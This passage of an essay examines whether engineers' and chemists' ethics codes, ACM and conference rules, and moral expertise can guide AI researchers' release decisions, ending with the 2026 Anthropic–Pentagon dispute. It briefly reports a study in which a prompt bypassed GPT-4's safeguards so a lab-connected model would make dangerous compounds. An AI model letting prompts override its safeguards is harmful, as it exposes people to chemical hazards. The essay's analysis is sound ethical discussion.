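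No such agreement covered napalm when Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, led the team that developed the sticky incendiary gel in 1942. American aircraft dropped napalm bombs on Tokyo in March 1945, in a raid that killed perhaps 100,000 people, and American forces used a later version in Vietnam. When journalists questioned Fieser in the 1960s, he replied that inventing napalm gave him no right to judge its morality.

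Fieser's answer is a good reason for an inventor not to claim the final decision, but a poor reason for having no opinion. Inventing a weapon doesn't make a chemist an authority on when a country may use it, and most people would not want weapons scientists to run their own foreign policy. Fieser was also working for an elected government in a war that few Americans regretted fighting. But he needed no special right to judge whether to burn a city, since anyone may have a view on that. He had more reason than most to form one, because he was choosing whether to work on the weapon, and he knew in unusual detail what it would do.

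Napalm falls outside the Chemical Weapons Convention because it kills mainly by burning rather than poisoning. A separate 1980 agreement restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians but doesn't prohibit making them. No treaty, then, rules out Fieser's job outright for a chemist today. The Hague guidelines call on chemists to prevent "harmful or unethical developments in research and innovation", but the chemist would have to decide whether napalm was one. Codes are most definite about weapons that governments have already banned and leave much more to the individual in other cases.

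### Applying the chemists' codes to AI

In 2025 Spotte-Smith, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied these codes to AI in *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences*. The paper compares the American society's 2019 text, the Global Chemists' Code, the Hague guidelines and the code of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The four texts broadly agree on five duties. Chemists should protect the wellbeing of people and the environment, including future generations. They should share ideas and credit their sources, avoid inherently harmful activities such as plagiarism and misusing technology, add to knowledge by speaking truthfully, and protect health, safety and security.

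Spotte-Smith then compared the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT with this list. Training and running them uses a lot of energy and water, which harms the environment. They can repeat other people's text without credit and leak private information, and they produce likely text whether or not it is true. They also reproduce racist and sexist prejudices, and their developers have relied on badly paid workers to filter out disturbing material. Spotte-Smith concluded that such models are "essentially incompatible with the moral practice of chemistry". Models built for chemistry alone, such as those that predict how proteins fold, did much better, since they mostly learn from open scientific data and can't produce bigoted text. Their main fault is the resources they use.

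The points about credit and truth are the most persuasive, because they concern what chemists promise each other directly. If a chemist publishes a paragraph that a model copied from someone else, the chemist has plagiarised, and not knowing about it is a weak excuse. But this is an argument for checking what a model produces. It would rule out using one only if checking were impossible or took longer than doing the work by hand. Much of the evidence concerns models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

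The larger difficulty is that Spotte-Smith refuses to weigh benefits against harms. One reason is that nobody can measure them properly. Chemists often don't know what a new compound will do to people or the environment, and it isn't obvious when to stop counting its effects. The other is that the total can look good even when the benefits and harms are unfairly distributed. Chemical plants serve millions of customers, but their pollution affects the people who live nearby, who in the United States are disproportionately Black.

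Both are real problems, and the fairness problem is a strong objection to simply adding up harms and benefits. But a chemist can give extra weight to harm that falls on a few people, or refuse to impose it at all, and still count the benefits. Chemists also still need to make estimates when outcomes are uncertain. The American society's 2024 code calls for risk assessment and for minimising harm to health and the environment, and nobody can do that without comparing courses of action.

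Water use shows why a comparison is needed. Spotte-Smith cites an estimate that GPT-3 used about a litre of water for every 20 to 100 queries. A chemist who sent it 50 queries a day would have used 0.5 to 2.5 litres a day. A laboratory condenser cooled with tap water at a litre a minute uses 60 litres an hour, and no chemist thinks the codes forbid condensers. The total for all users of AI is far larger, but so is the total benefit, and Spotte-Smith has ruled out weighing one against the other.

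Spotte-Smith can't quite keep to this rule. Chemists still use harmful solvents, plastics and cobalt while they look for replacements, and the paper recommends that they treat AI the same way, keeping it where it offers "truly unique, necessary benefits" and giving it up for writing, coding and looking things up. Deciding which benefits are necessary enough to excuse the harm means weighing one against the other. If the codes really made general-purpose models incompatible with moral chemistry, a useful result would not excuse using them, any more than it would excuse faking data.

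Spotte-Smith also acknowledges relying mostly on American codes and having no significant training in philosophy, and cautions that the conclusions may not apply to industrial chemists whose employers require them to use AI. The paper is mainly about chemists who use models and says less about the companies that release them.

Its example of an automated laboratory comes closest to a release decision. Researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that it could plan and run experiments, and found that the right prompt could bypass its safeguards and direct it to make dangerous or illegal compounds. This makes it harder for chemists to keep their promise not to develop destructive technologies, though Spotte-Smith doesn't think it makes using such models wrong in itself. An AI researcher who tests a model for this ability can rely on the treaty for the rule that nobody should make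 nerve agents, but still has to judge how much help with a synthesis is too much, and none of these codes gives a threshold.

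## Are AI researchers enough like engineers or chemists to owe the same duties?

AI researchers have codes of ethics, but a researcher can spend a whole career at an AI developer without agreeing to one. The broadest code is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, which adopted the current version in June 2018. A smaller society has adapted that code for AI, and the conferences where researchers publish have their own rules.

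### What the existing codes imply about release

ACM's code (2018) makes the public good "the paramount consideration", much as NSPE's code does with public safety. Under the ACM code, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently while people use it, or not deploy it. If misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system.

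The rule about unpredictable systems works well for a model that the developer hosts and can change. A developer that has published the weights could keep reassessing the model but could not act on what it found, so it would follow the rule's wording without serving its purpose. But ACM also praises free and open source software as a way of helping society, so researchers on either side of an argument about open weights could cite the code.

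Under the ACM code, a member who sees signs of a risk must report them, and if leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. This is weaker than NSPE's duty to notify an authority, but the American chemists' code has no equivalent. The ACM code is also clearer than either about confidentiality. Members may disclose confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence that somebody has broken the law, an organisation's regulations or the code. This would allow a tester to give the authorities evidence that a manager had skipped a step in the company's release policy.

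One of the fictional cases ACM uses to illustrate its code is about a release. Quinn, a medical researcher, has built a program that links anonymous genetic results, clinical diagnoses and social media posts, and wants to publish it so that other people can look for bugs. ACM warns that publication could help somebody identify the patients. It recommends that Quinn first consult the ethics board that approved the study, and consider sharing the program only on request and under restricted terms. ACM adds that the board's members may lack the technical knowledge to see the danger. In that case, somebody on Quinn's team has to explain it to them, and the team can't treat the board's approval as proof that publication is safe.

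The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted its code in January 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. AAAI copied most of ACM's code word for word, replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional", so the two codes have the same rules on risk, deployment and whistleblowing. Both also give leaders greater responsibility. This suits AI companies, where leaders decide on releases, but neither society can discipline a chief executive who is not a member.

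### What happens to someone who breaks the rules

ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans from its conferences and journals. Under ACM's procedures in place in 2022, somebody normally had to complain within 180 days of the violation, though the chair of the ethics committee could accept a later complaint. An AI model's faults may take longer than 180 days to emerge. If a case went before ACM's full council, a penalty needed the votes of three quarters of the council's members. AAAI can also suspend or expel members.

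Few people use these procedures. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported in early 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under the code. Only two to five of them fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. The committee that deals with plagiarism and other publishing offences received about 100. Even if most members behave well, a code that covers every kind of computing worldwide should produce more than a handful of serious complaints. The numbers are probably low because people don't think of ACM when something goes wrong at work.

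Conferences have more immediate power over academic researchers, whose careers depend heavily on getting papers accepted. The code of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has the most direct rule on release: researchers should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow for controlled use, such as requiring users to follow a code of conduct. That requirement is a weak safeguard, because a criminal can agree to the code and then break it. NeurIPS also wants researchers to share enough for others to reproduce and check their work, which can include the model's weights.

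NeurIPS can refuse to present work that violates its code, but it seldom does. When NeurIPS (2026) recruited ethics reviewers in May, it told them that ethics review is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". They mainly see papers that ordinary reviewers have flagged, and they recommend ways to reduce the risks. When the conference has rejected a paper for a gross violation, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to submit a revised version. *Research Ethics*, the policy of ICML, another large conference, adapts the NeurIPS code. It requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify the risks of their work and to explain their decisions.

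These conferences are much stricter about honesty in the papers themselves. A third conference, ICLR, has been rejecting papers that contain certain AI-generated falsehoods, which it treats as violations of its code of ethics. If someone abuses the review system in one paper, ICML may reject every other paper by any of its authors, including those who didn't know about the abuse. As a result, a researcher currently risks more by submitting a careless bibliography than by publishing a dangerous model. The difference is understandable, because an editor can prove in a few minutes that a reference doesn't exist, whereas people can argue for years about whether a harm was foreseeable.

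None of this applies to the releases that matter most, because a company doesn't need a conference's permission to sell a model and may never submit a paper about it.

### The case for a stronger profession

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, wants AI researchers to develop much stronger norms. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to a teenager who has just discovered its powers and lacks the judgement to control them. His model is the biologists who work with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for inventing it, helped to bring scientists together after a nightmare in which she wondered what Hitler would have done with it. By Reich's account, they agreed not to edit human eggs, sperm or embryos. When a researcher edited embryos anyway, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their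 invitations, journals refused his papers and China put him in prison. Reich said that almost nobody could name an AI scientist whom the profession had cast out because of a model.

The comparison is good, but Reich overstates how effective the biologists were. At an international summit in 2015, scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until they had settled the safety questions, but they did not formally ban it. In November 2018, the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who were already born. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public, and the profession punished him only after the twins were born. Fear of the same punishment may have deterred others, but in AI an equally late reaction could not undo the release of a model whose weights thousands of people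 had already copied.

Ostracism also works best when everybody can recognise the forbidden act. A scientist cannot edit an embryo and start a pregnancy by accident, so scientists did not have to argue about whether He Jiankui had done something forbidden. A developer that releases a dangerous model will usually have believed it was safe, and many of its peers may have agreed. AI researchers could more easily shun somebody who hid a test result, since that is deliberate and they would all recognise it as wrong.

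Reich gave the example of a model that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime, and suspected that building one would not harm a researcher's career. But in 2020 more than a thousand researchers signed a letter against a planned paper of nearly this kind, and the publisher said it would not appear. AI researchers can evidently act together against work they think is plainly bad, but they have had less practice with useful models that might also be dangerous.

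In its position statement, NSPE goes further and brings in the law. It says people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the standards of engineering licensure. It wants the other technical staff on such projects to meet the same ethical standards, so that the whole team puts the public first. It also thinks upgrades need the same standard of care as the original launch, which is a sensible rule for models that developers replace every few months.

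The word "direct" is difficult to apply to AI. A system that controls a power station clearly has a direct impact on public safety, but a general model that answers a nurse's question about a dose and then a teenager's question about homework is much harder to classify. And if NSPE succeeded on AI but failed to end the licensing exemptions for manufacturers, the person who trains a model for a car would need a licence, while the person who designs the brakes might not.

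### Mittelstadt's four differences

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known argument against relying on professional ethics in AI. By then, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many had settled on principles very similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought this agreement mattered less than it seemed to, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

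The first is a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. Doctors may disagree about treatment, but they all work for the patient's health. An AI developer has no equivalent of the patient. Its users, its shareholders and the people its product affects may want different things, and Mittelstadt argues that employees owe their main duty to the shareholders.

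Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was mostly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do good. Later versions gave more weight to the patient's own choices. Some of the largest changes followed scandals. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and a study of untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, contributed to new rules for American research in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. Mittelstadt adds that a doctor often sees the result of a bad decision quickly, while someone who trains a model may never learn what it did to people, and that this distance from the victims makes unethical behaviour more likely.

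His third difference is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have worked out over many years, and they rarely decide a case by thinking about "beneficence". AI developers had principles such as "fairness", which people can interpret in incompatible ways, and had to work out for themselves what to build.

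Finally, doctors are accountable. A negligent doctor can lose a licence, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to ACM to write software.

Some of Mittelstadt's argument is now out of date. Developers have since built tests for dangerous abilities, and some have written policies that tie release decisions to the results. These are ways to put "avoid harm" into practice, though the companies themselves decide what counts as passing. AI has also begun to acquire a history. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 led OpenAI to change its procedures, much as accidents have changed engineering. Mittelstadt is still right that AI researchers have no equivalent of a patient, and mostly right about accountability, at least for individuals.

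### The same tests for engineers and chemists

Mittelstadt compared AI only with medicine. His tests give a different result when we apply them to engineering and chemistry, whose codes people more often propose for AI.

| Test | Doctors | Engineers | Chemists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common aim and duty to a client | The patient's health, with a legal duty to put the patient first | Many kinds of client; the public's safety comes before the client's wishes | No single client; the newest American code puts safety first | No single client; the ACM and AAAI codes put the public good first |
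| Professional history | Centuries of shared norms, revised after scandals | Licensing laws since 1907 in the United States; lessons from accidents such as Challenger | National American code since 1965; lessons from Bhopal and chemical warfare | ACM code since 1972, AAAI code since 2019; few settled norms on release |
| Proven methods | Clinical policies, precedents and ethics committees | Technical standards and sealed plans; weaker for new technology | Legal limits and inspections for known chemicals; weaker for new ones | Tests for dangerous abilities, but no common pass mark |
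| Accountability | Licence, medical boards and malpractice law | Licence and seal for a minority; most have neither | Usually no licence; prison for making chemical weapons | No licence; expulsion from a society or rejection of a paper |

Chemists do badly on the first test and, except where weapons are involved, not much better on the last. A chemist at a pesticide company works for an employer, sells to farmers and may affect children who live near the fields. The chemist has no patient and usually no licence to lose. Mittelstadt's differences therefore distinguish AI from medicine much more than from chemistry. If AI researchers have no professional duties because they lack a client or a licence, then neither do most chemists.

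How closely AI researchers resemble engineers depends on the kind of engineer. A structural engineer who seals plans for a public building is fairly close to a doctor, but an unlicensed factory engineer whose managers can overrule any objection is in much the same position as a tester at OpenAI.

Chemists' real advantage is in the third row. A chemist working with a known substance can look up the legal limit, and governments have already banned the worst uses. This advantage shrinks when the substance is new or the evidence is disputed, as it was with chlorpyrifos.

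Mittelstadt designed the four tests to predict whether a set of principles will change what people do. Members of a profession that fails all four can still have the duties, because the duty to take care over foreseeable harm depends on what a person knows and can do. The first person to handle a new poison owed other people some care, even before any chemists' society existed. But without such institutions, the rest of us can be less confident that the person will act on the duty.

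### Differences that are particular to AI

Engineers usually know what they are designing for. A bridge has a maximum load, and the EPA sets limits for chlorpyrifos crop by crop. A general AI model has no fixed list of uses. Mittelstadt points out that people can in principle use AI wherever they now use human expertise. Many chemicals also have several uses, but the size of an order can help reveal misuse. An ink maker who orders far more thiodiglycol than the business could need will attract attention. The number of requests sent to an AI model may not help in the same way, because a customer repairing a network may send about as many as a customer attacking one.

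Researchers can't foresee every use of a powerful AI model, so their duty is easier to define if it focuses more on what the model can do than on what each customer wants.

AI models are also easier to copy than chemicals. A chemist needs ingredients and equipment to make more of a poison, and inspectors can look for both, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. A flaw in a popular model also reaches all its users at once, whereas a flaw in a bridge design endangers people on the bridges built to that design. However, the developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once, which can make AI safer than a bridge. AI researchers therefore have a weaker case for delay than engineers when a release is easy to reverse, and a stronger one when the developer wants to publish the weights.

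The lack of an agreed safety standard is probably the most serious difference. An engineer can refuse to seal a plan simply because it doesn't meet the building regulations. A researcher who refuses to approve a model has to argue that the company's own standard is wrong or that the model fails it. In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) identified the difficulty of agreeing on shared standards as a major obstacle to auditing AI. Work on standards was furthest along for narrow products such as self-driving cars, and most of the standards were voluntary. Developers now have some legal obligations, but OpenAI, for example, still sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability.

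The lack of a standard puts AI researchers roughly where Thiokol's engineers were on the night before the Challenger launch, when people were still arguing about what temperature the booster could withstand. Under the ACM and AAAI codes, when a system is becoming part of the infrastructure of society and no appropriate standard of care exists, professionals must make sure that one is developed. Most engineers and chemists no longer have to think about this duty, but the most widely used AI models are arguably such systems. A researcher can help write a common test for cyberattacks without having any say over a particular release.

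### An experiment with the ACM code

Even a good code may have no effect on the people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each person imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company and read 11 short dilemmas. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The team took most of the dilemmas from questions developers had posted online and based two on real scandals.

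The team randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other read that the backbone was the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. After adjusting for the chance that one of the 11 dilemmas might show a difference by luck, the team found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they counted only the students who had clearly spent time on the code.

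One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software to cheat the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. This result gives little reason to hope that a code will stop people from gaming the safety tests of an AI model.

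However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of those who had not. The gap among students was about the same size. These gaps could be real, but with groups this small they could easily be due to chance. On some other dilemmas, there was little the code could improve. For example, nearly all the students refused to take company data home, whether or not they had seen the code.

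The comparison was also demanding, because the team had told both groups that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore tested whether a written code adds anything to that message. Participants also only had to say what they would do, with no manager present and no job at risk. A code might matter more when a tester needs to point to a rule while refusing an order, which is one of the functions Frankel listed.

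Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called keeping the code up to date admirable in a press release from NC State (2018), but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. The students' answers hint that knowing about real cases may help. Nineteen of them recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of those 19 said they would write the cheating software, while some of the others said they would. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, or they may have learned the right answer from the story. Teaching AI researchers about real failures such as the Hugging Face break-in would still take little effort.

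Earlier studies in other fields had given mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. Mittelstadt cites a review of many such studies, which found that a code has a visible effect when the organisation enforces it and makes it part of the culture, but not merely by existing. The ACM experiment fits that pattern, since participants had nothing to lose by ignoring the code. Also, only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM, and 39 of those knew that it had a code of ethics.

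### The software licence that few people wanted

A licence is the obvious way to enforce a code, and American engineers have already tried to license software developers. Texas became the first state to license them in 1998. According to Hadley, the idea was unpopular with developers, and ACM opposed it as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

Supporters of licensing persisted because software increasingly controlled things that engineers need a licence to design. NSPE's examples were emergency dispatching and power grids. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), NSPE developed a national exam with the Texas licensing board and two organisations of electrical and computer engineers. NCEES first offered it in 2013. By the time NCEES announced it would drop the exam, 81 people had taken it in five sittings. The last sitting was in April 2019.

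The exam put some people off. IEEE-USA InSight explained that candidates first had to pass a general exam in engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. AI researchers who trained in mathematics, physics or linguistics would have the same problem. Hadley also blames generous exemptions and weak enforcement in Texas, and concludes that the history does not bode well for licensing AI developers.

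That conclusion is a fair forecast of what the industry will accept. But the exam's failure does not show that a compulsory licence wouldn't make software safer, because hardly any developers needed this one. Unlike a structural engineer's licence, it usually didn't allow them to do any work that an unlicensed colleague couldn't. Few people will study for a difficult exam without that benefit, however much they care about the public.

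Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems first, such as facial recognition for the police, and finds it odd that we license many professions but not the people who build machines to replace them. A government could also license companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability. A company licence would put pressure on the people who decide on releases, while a personal licence would protect a tester who disagreed with them.

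If testers were individually licensed, they would need something to sign. At OpenAI, the natural candidate is the Capabilities Report, which records the test results. A licensed tester could not honestly certify that a model is safe, because there is no agreed definition of "safe". But the tester could certify that the team ran the tests competently and left out nothing important, much as an engineer signs for one part of a large project. If the law required that signature, a chief executive could still release a model against the tester's advice, but not on the basis of a report the tester had refused to sign.

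## Are ethical and geopolitical judgements outside researchers' expertise?

A tester who reports that a model can break into a hospital's network is reporting something they are trained to measure. Their training gives them much less basis for adding that nobody should release the model because it would upset the balance of power between the United States and China. Under engineers' competence clause, somebody who designs foundations shouldn't approve the wiring, even though wiring is easier to understand than the causes of a war.

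The objection has force because engineers must stay within their competence as well as put public safety first, and anyone who wants AI researchers to meet one standard ought to want them to meet the other. Building a model takes mathematics, programming and experimentation, which don't teach a researcher how propaganda changes an election or when a threatened government will back down. The researcher may also do more damage than an equally ignorant member of the public, because politicians and journalists tend to treat a leading computer scientist as an authority on everything AI affects. On this view, researchers should report what a model can do and leave judgements about the consequences to people who study them.

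But the clause works for engineers because an electrical engineer is usually available to approve the wiring. It isn't obvious who the equivalent specialist would be for a decision to release an AI model, or whether there is one.

### Knowledge, moral reasoning and the right to decide

People who make this objection usually claim that researchers know too little about how a model will affect society, have no particular skill in moral reasoning, and have no right to decide for everybody else. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

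The claim that researchers lack the relevant knowledge is partly right, as OpenAI's early alarm over GPT-2 suggests. Anderson (2025), in *Technologists & Ethicists*, notes that the internet's inventors had scientific and medical information in mind, and asks which of them imagined what pornographers and sex traffickers would do with it. But specialists in politics are not very good at prediction either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over many years from 284 professional commentators and advisers on political and economic trends for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and specialists in a subject were hardly better than well-read people from other fields. A researcher who spent a few months reading about election interference, or worked with somebody who had, could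 probably close much of the gap with specialists.

Moral reasoning also looks teachable. Anderson compares the ethicist to someone who has the algebra for a moral problem, and the technologist to someone who has the numbers. In an experiment published in 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The team also tracked some of the students' purchases at campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% among the rest. The experiment showed that a short course can change what people think and, slightly, what they do, but it didn't show that the students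 who changed their minds were right.

Training in ethics or geopolitics would not give AI researchers the right to decide how powerful AI is released. Suppose a town's traffic engineer also had degrees in economics and moral philosophy, and correctly worked out that closing the high street would be best for everyone. The engineer still couldn't close it, because that decision belongs to the council, which residents can vote out. Residents have a claim to a say because they will live with the result, whether or not they could work out the best option themselves.

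Training can't answer this part of the objection, which concerns legitimacy, but it applies to more people than researchers. A chief executive has authority to commit a company, but the strangers its model may harm never gave the executive authority over them. So this argument can't justify keeping researchers out of a release decision while leaving it to their employer. It also doesn't require researchers to keep quiet, just as it gave Louis Fieser no reason to avoid forming an opinion about napalm.

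### Value judgements inside a test result

Even reporting the facts and leaving the values to others is hard. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, anyone would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of such errors inductive risk.

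Suppose two people agree that releasing a model would bring a benefit worth 1 unit and carry a 2% chance of a certain serious harm. One of them counts the harm as a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, which is more than the benefit, so this person would hold the model back. The other counts the same harm as a loss of 20 units, which makes the expected loss 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units, so this person would release it. They reach opposite decisions from the same evidence because they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

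If the benefit is *B* and the harm is *H*, release makes sense on this reckoning only when the probability of harm is below *B*/*H*. With the benefit set at 1, that limit is 1% for the person who values the harm at 100 and 5% for the person who values it at 20. More testing could bring them to agree only if it moved the probability below 1% or above 5%.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims. They can report probabilities and leave the value judgements to whoever has to act. This is good advice for an AI tester, up to a point. Rudner had anticipated it and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the claim that it is 2%, and still has to decide how much evidence that claim needs.

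Heather Douglas, whose account of recklessness and negligence applied to scientists in general, found a more practical difficulty. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Between 1978 and 1990, different pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Pathologists have to decide whether to count a borderline slide as a tumour before anybody can calculate a probability, and their decision may help to over-regulate a chemical or to expose people to it.

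AI testers have borderline results too. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts to break into a protected network. It succeeds once, and in seven others it gets most of the way before running out of time. The success rate is 0.5% if the tester counts only the full success, and 4% if the tester counts all eight. If those rates were also the chance of serious harm, which is a big simplification, the person who values the harm at 100 would release the model at 0.5% and hold it back at 4%. The tester would have determined whether the model was released by choosing how to score seven attempts, possibly without noticing.

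The tester can avoid this by reporting both figures. But nobody can report every borderline choice from months of testing, and a tester needs some idea of which harms matter to pick out the choices a chief executive should hear about. Researchers therefore need some competence in values to do even their technical work well. That doesn't mean they should choose between 100 and 20 for everyone else. In a later book, Douglas accepts letting values affect how much evidence we demand, but not letting them stand in for evidence. A tester who hates the arms trade may reasonably ask for another hundred attempts before calling a model harmless, but may not score a failed attempt as a success.

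### Are ethicists the missing experts?

If researchers aren't qualified to put a value on the harm, perhaps moral philosophers are. Peter Singer argued for something close to this in *Moral Experts* (1972), when many philosophers in Britain thought it was not their job to tell people what to do. He pointed out that working out what one ought to do is often difficult, because a person has to gather the relevant facts, combine them with moral principles and watch for bias in their own favour. Philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts and are paid to think about such questions full time, so Singer expected them to be generally better than other people at reaching sound moral conclusions.

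For Singer to be right, philosophers need only practice and time, not a special way of seeing moral truth. The obvious objection is that they have had plenty of both and still disagree. Anderson calls ethics "a cacophony of conflicting voices", in which a follower of Kant and a follower of Ayn Rand will often reach opposite conclusions. But philosophers probably disagree less about particular cases than about their theories. It would be hard to find a moral philosopher of any school who thinks a developer should publish a model that gives terrorists a working recipe for nerve gas.

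David Archard also rejected the argument from disagreement, in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), but he had other reasons for doubting Singer. Philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implied that torturing a child for fun was acceptable, philosophers would reject it. So they have no separate source of moral knowledge that the rest of us should defer to. Archard allowed that they might have limited expertise in working out a full set of moral judgements, but he thought they shouldn't want deference, because people ought to make up their own minds and, in a democracy, govern themselves.

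Archard's point about deference seems stronger than his point about common sense. Almost everyone can add up, but an accountant is still worth hiring because people make mistakes in long calculations. An ethicist could similarly help the two people in the example find inconsistencies in their judgements. The one who values the harm at 20 may have valued a similar harm at 200 in an argument about a chemical plant, and should have to explain the difference. But an ethicist couldn't look up the correct value as a chemist looks up a boiling point, and the people who might suffer the harm would have no duty to accept the ethicist's figure.

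*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked them about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records of what they had done. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight matters, though they had stricter opinions on some subjects. For example, 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% among professors outside philosophy.

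These results don't refute Singer, who was writing about judgement. A doctor who smokes can still give sound advice about smoking. But the results give a developer little reason to expect an ethicist on a safety board to stand up to the chief executive when others won't.

Nobody has settled who counts as an AI ethicist. Frank and Klincewicz argue in their 2023 chapter *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that an AI ethicist needs a technical understanding of AI, so philosophers would need further study as well as engineers. They also describe how organisations can abuse ethical expertise. One expert argues for a proposal, another argues against it, and some special interest then determines what happens. This works because outsiders have no clear idea of what makes either person an expert. A developer that consulted enough ethicists could nearly always find one who approved of a release. Developers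 can also cut their ethics staff, as Microsoft did in March 2023 when it disbanded its Ethics and Society team.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Geopolitical judgements raise the same difficulties. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued publicly over who may limit what soldiers do with AI. Anthropic had already released its model Claude to the armed forces, so the dispute was about the conditions of access.

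On January 9, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (which select and attack targets without a person involved), both of which might be lawful.

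*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes a later court opinion at length, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company agree by February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on March 3. The government had never before publicly given that label to an American company.

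Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds, and the difference matters for the question of expertise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) allowed that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough". That is mostly a claim about how often the model makes mistakes, and the people who built and tested Claude are well placed to make it. O'Brien and Toropin quote Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, who called the limits reasonable and also thought that models of this kind were not ready for national security work, least of all for autonomous weapons.

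Calling a system "reliable enough" still involves a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. Anthropic may know how often Claude misidentifies a vehicle, but a commander probably knows more about the consequences of missing a target. Neither has special authority on how many civilian deaths are too many.

The limit on surveillance depends much more on moral and political judgement. Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, it is only legal because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI researchers can say with authority that a model could combine millions of such records into a picture of each person's life, but they have no more authority than other citizens on whether a democracy should permit it.

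### Who may set the limits?

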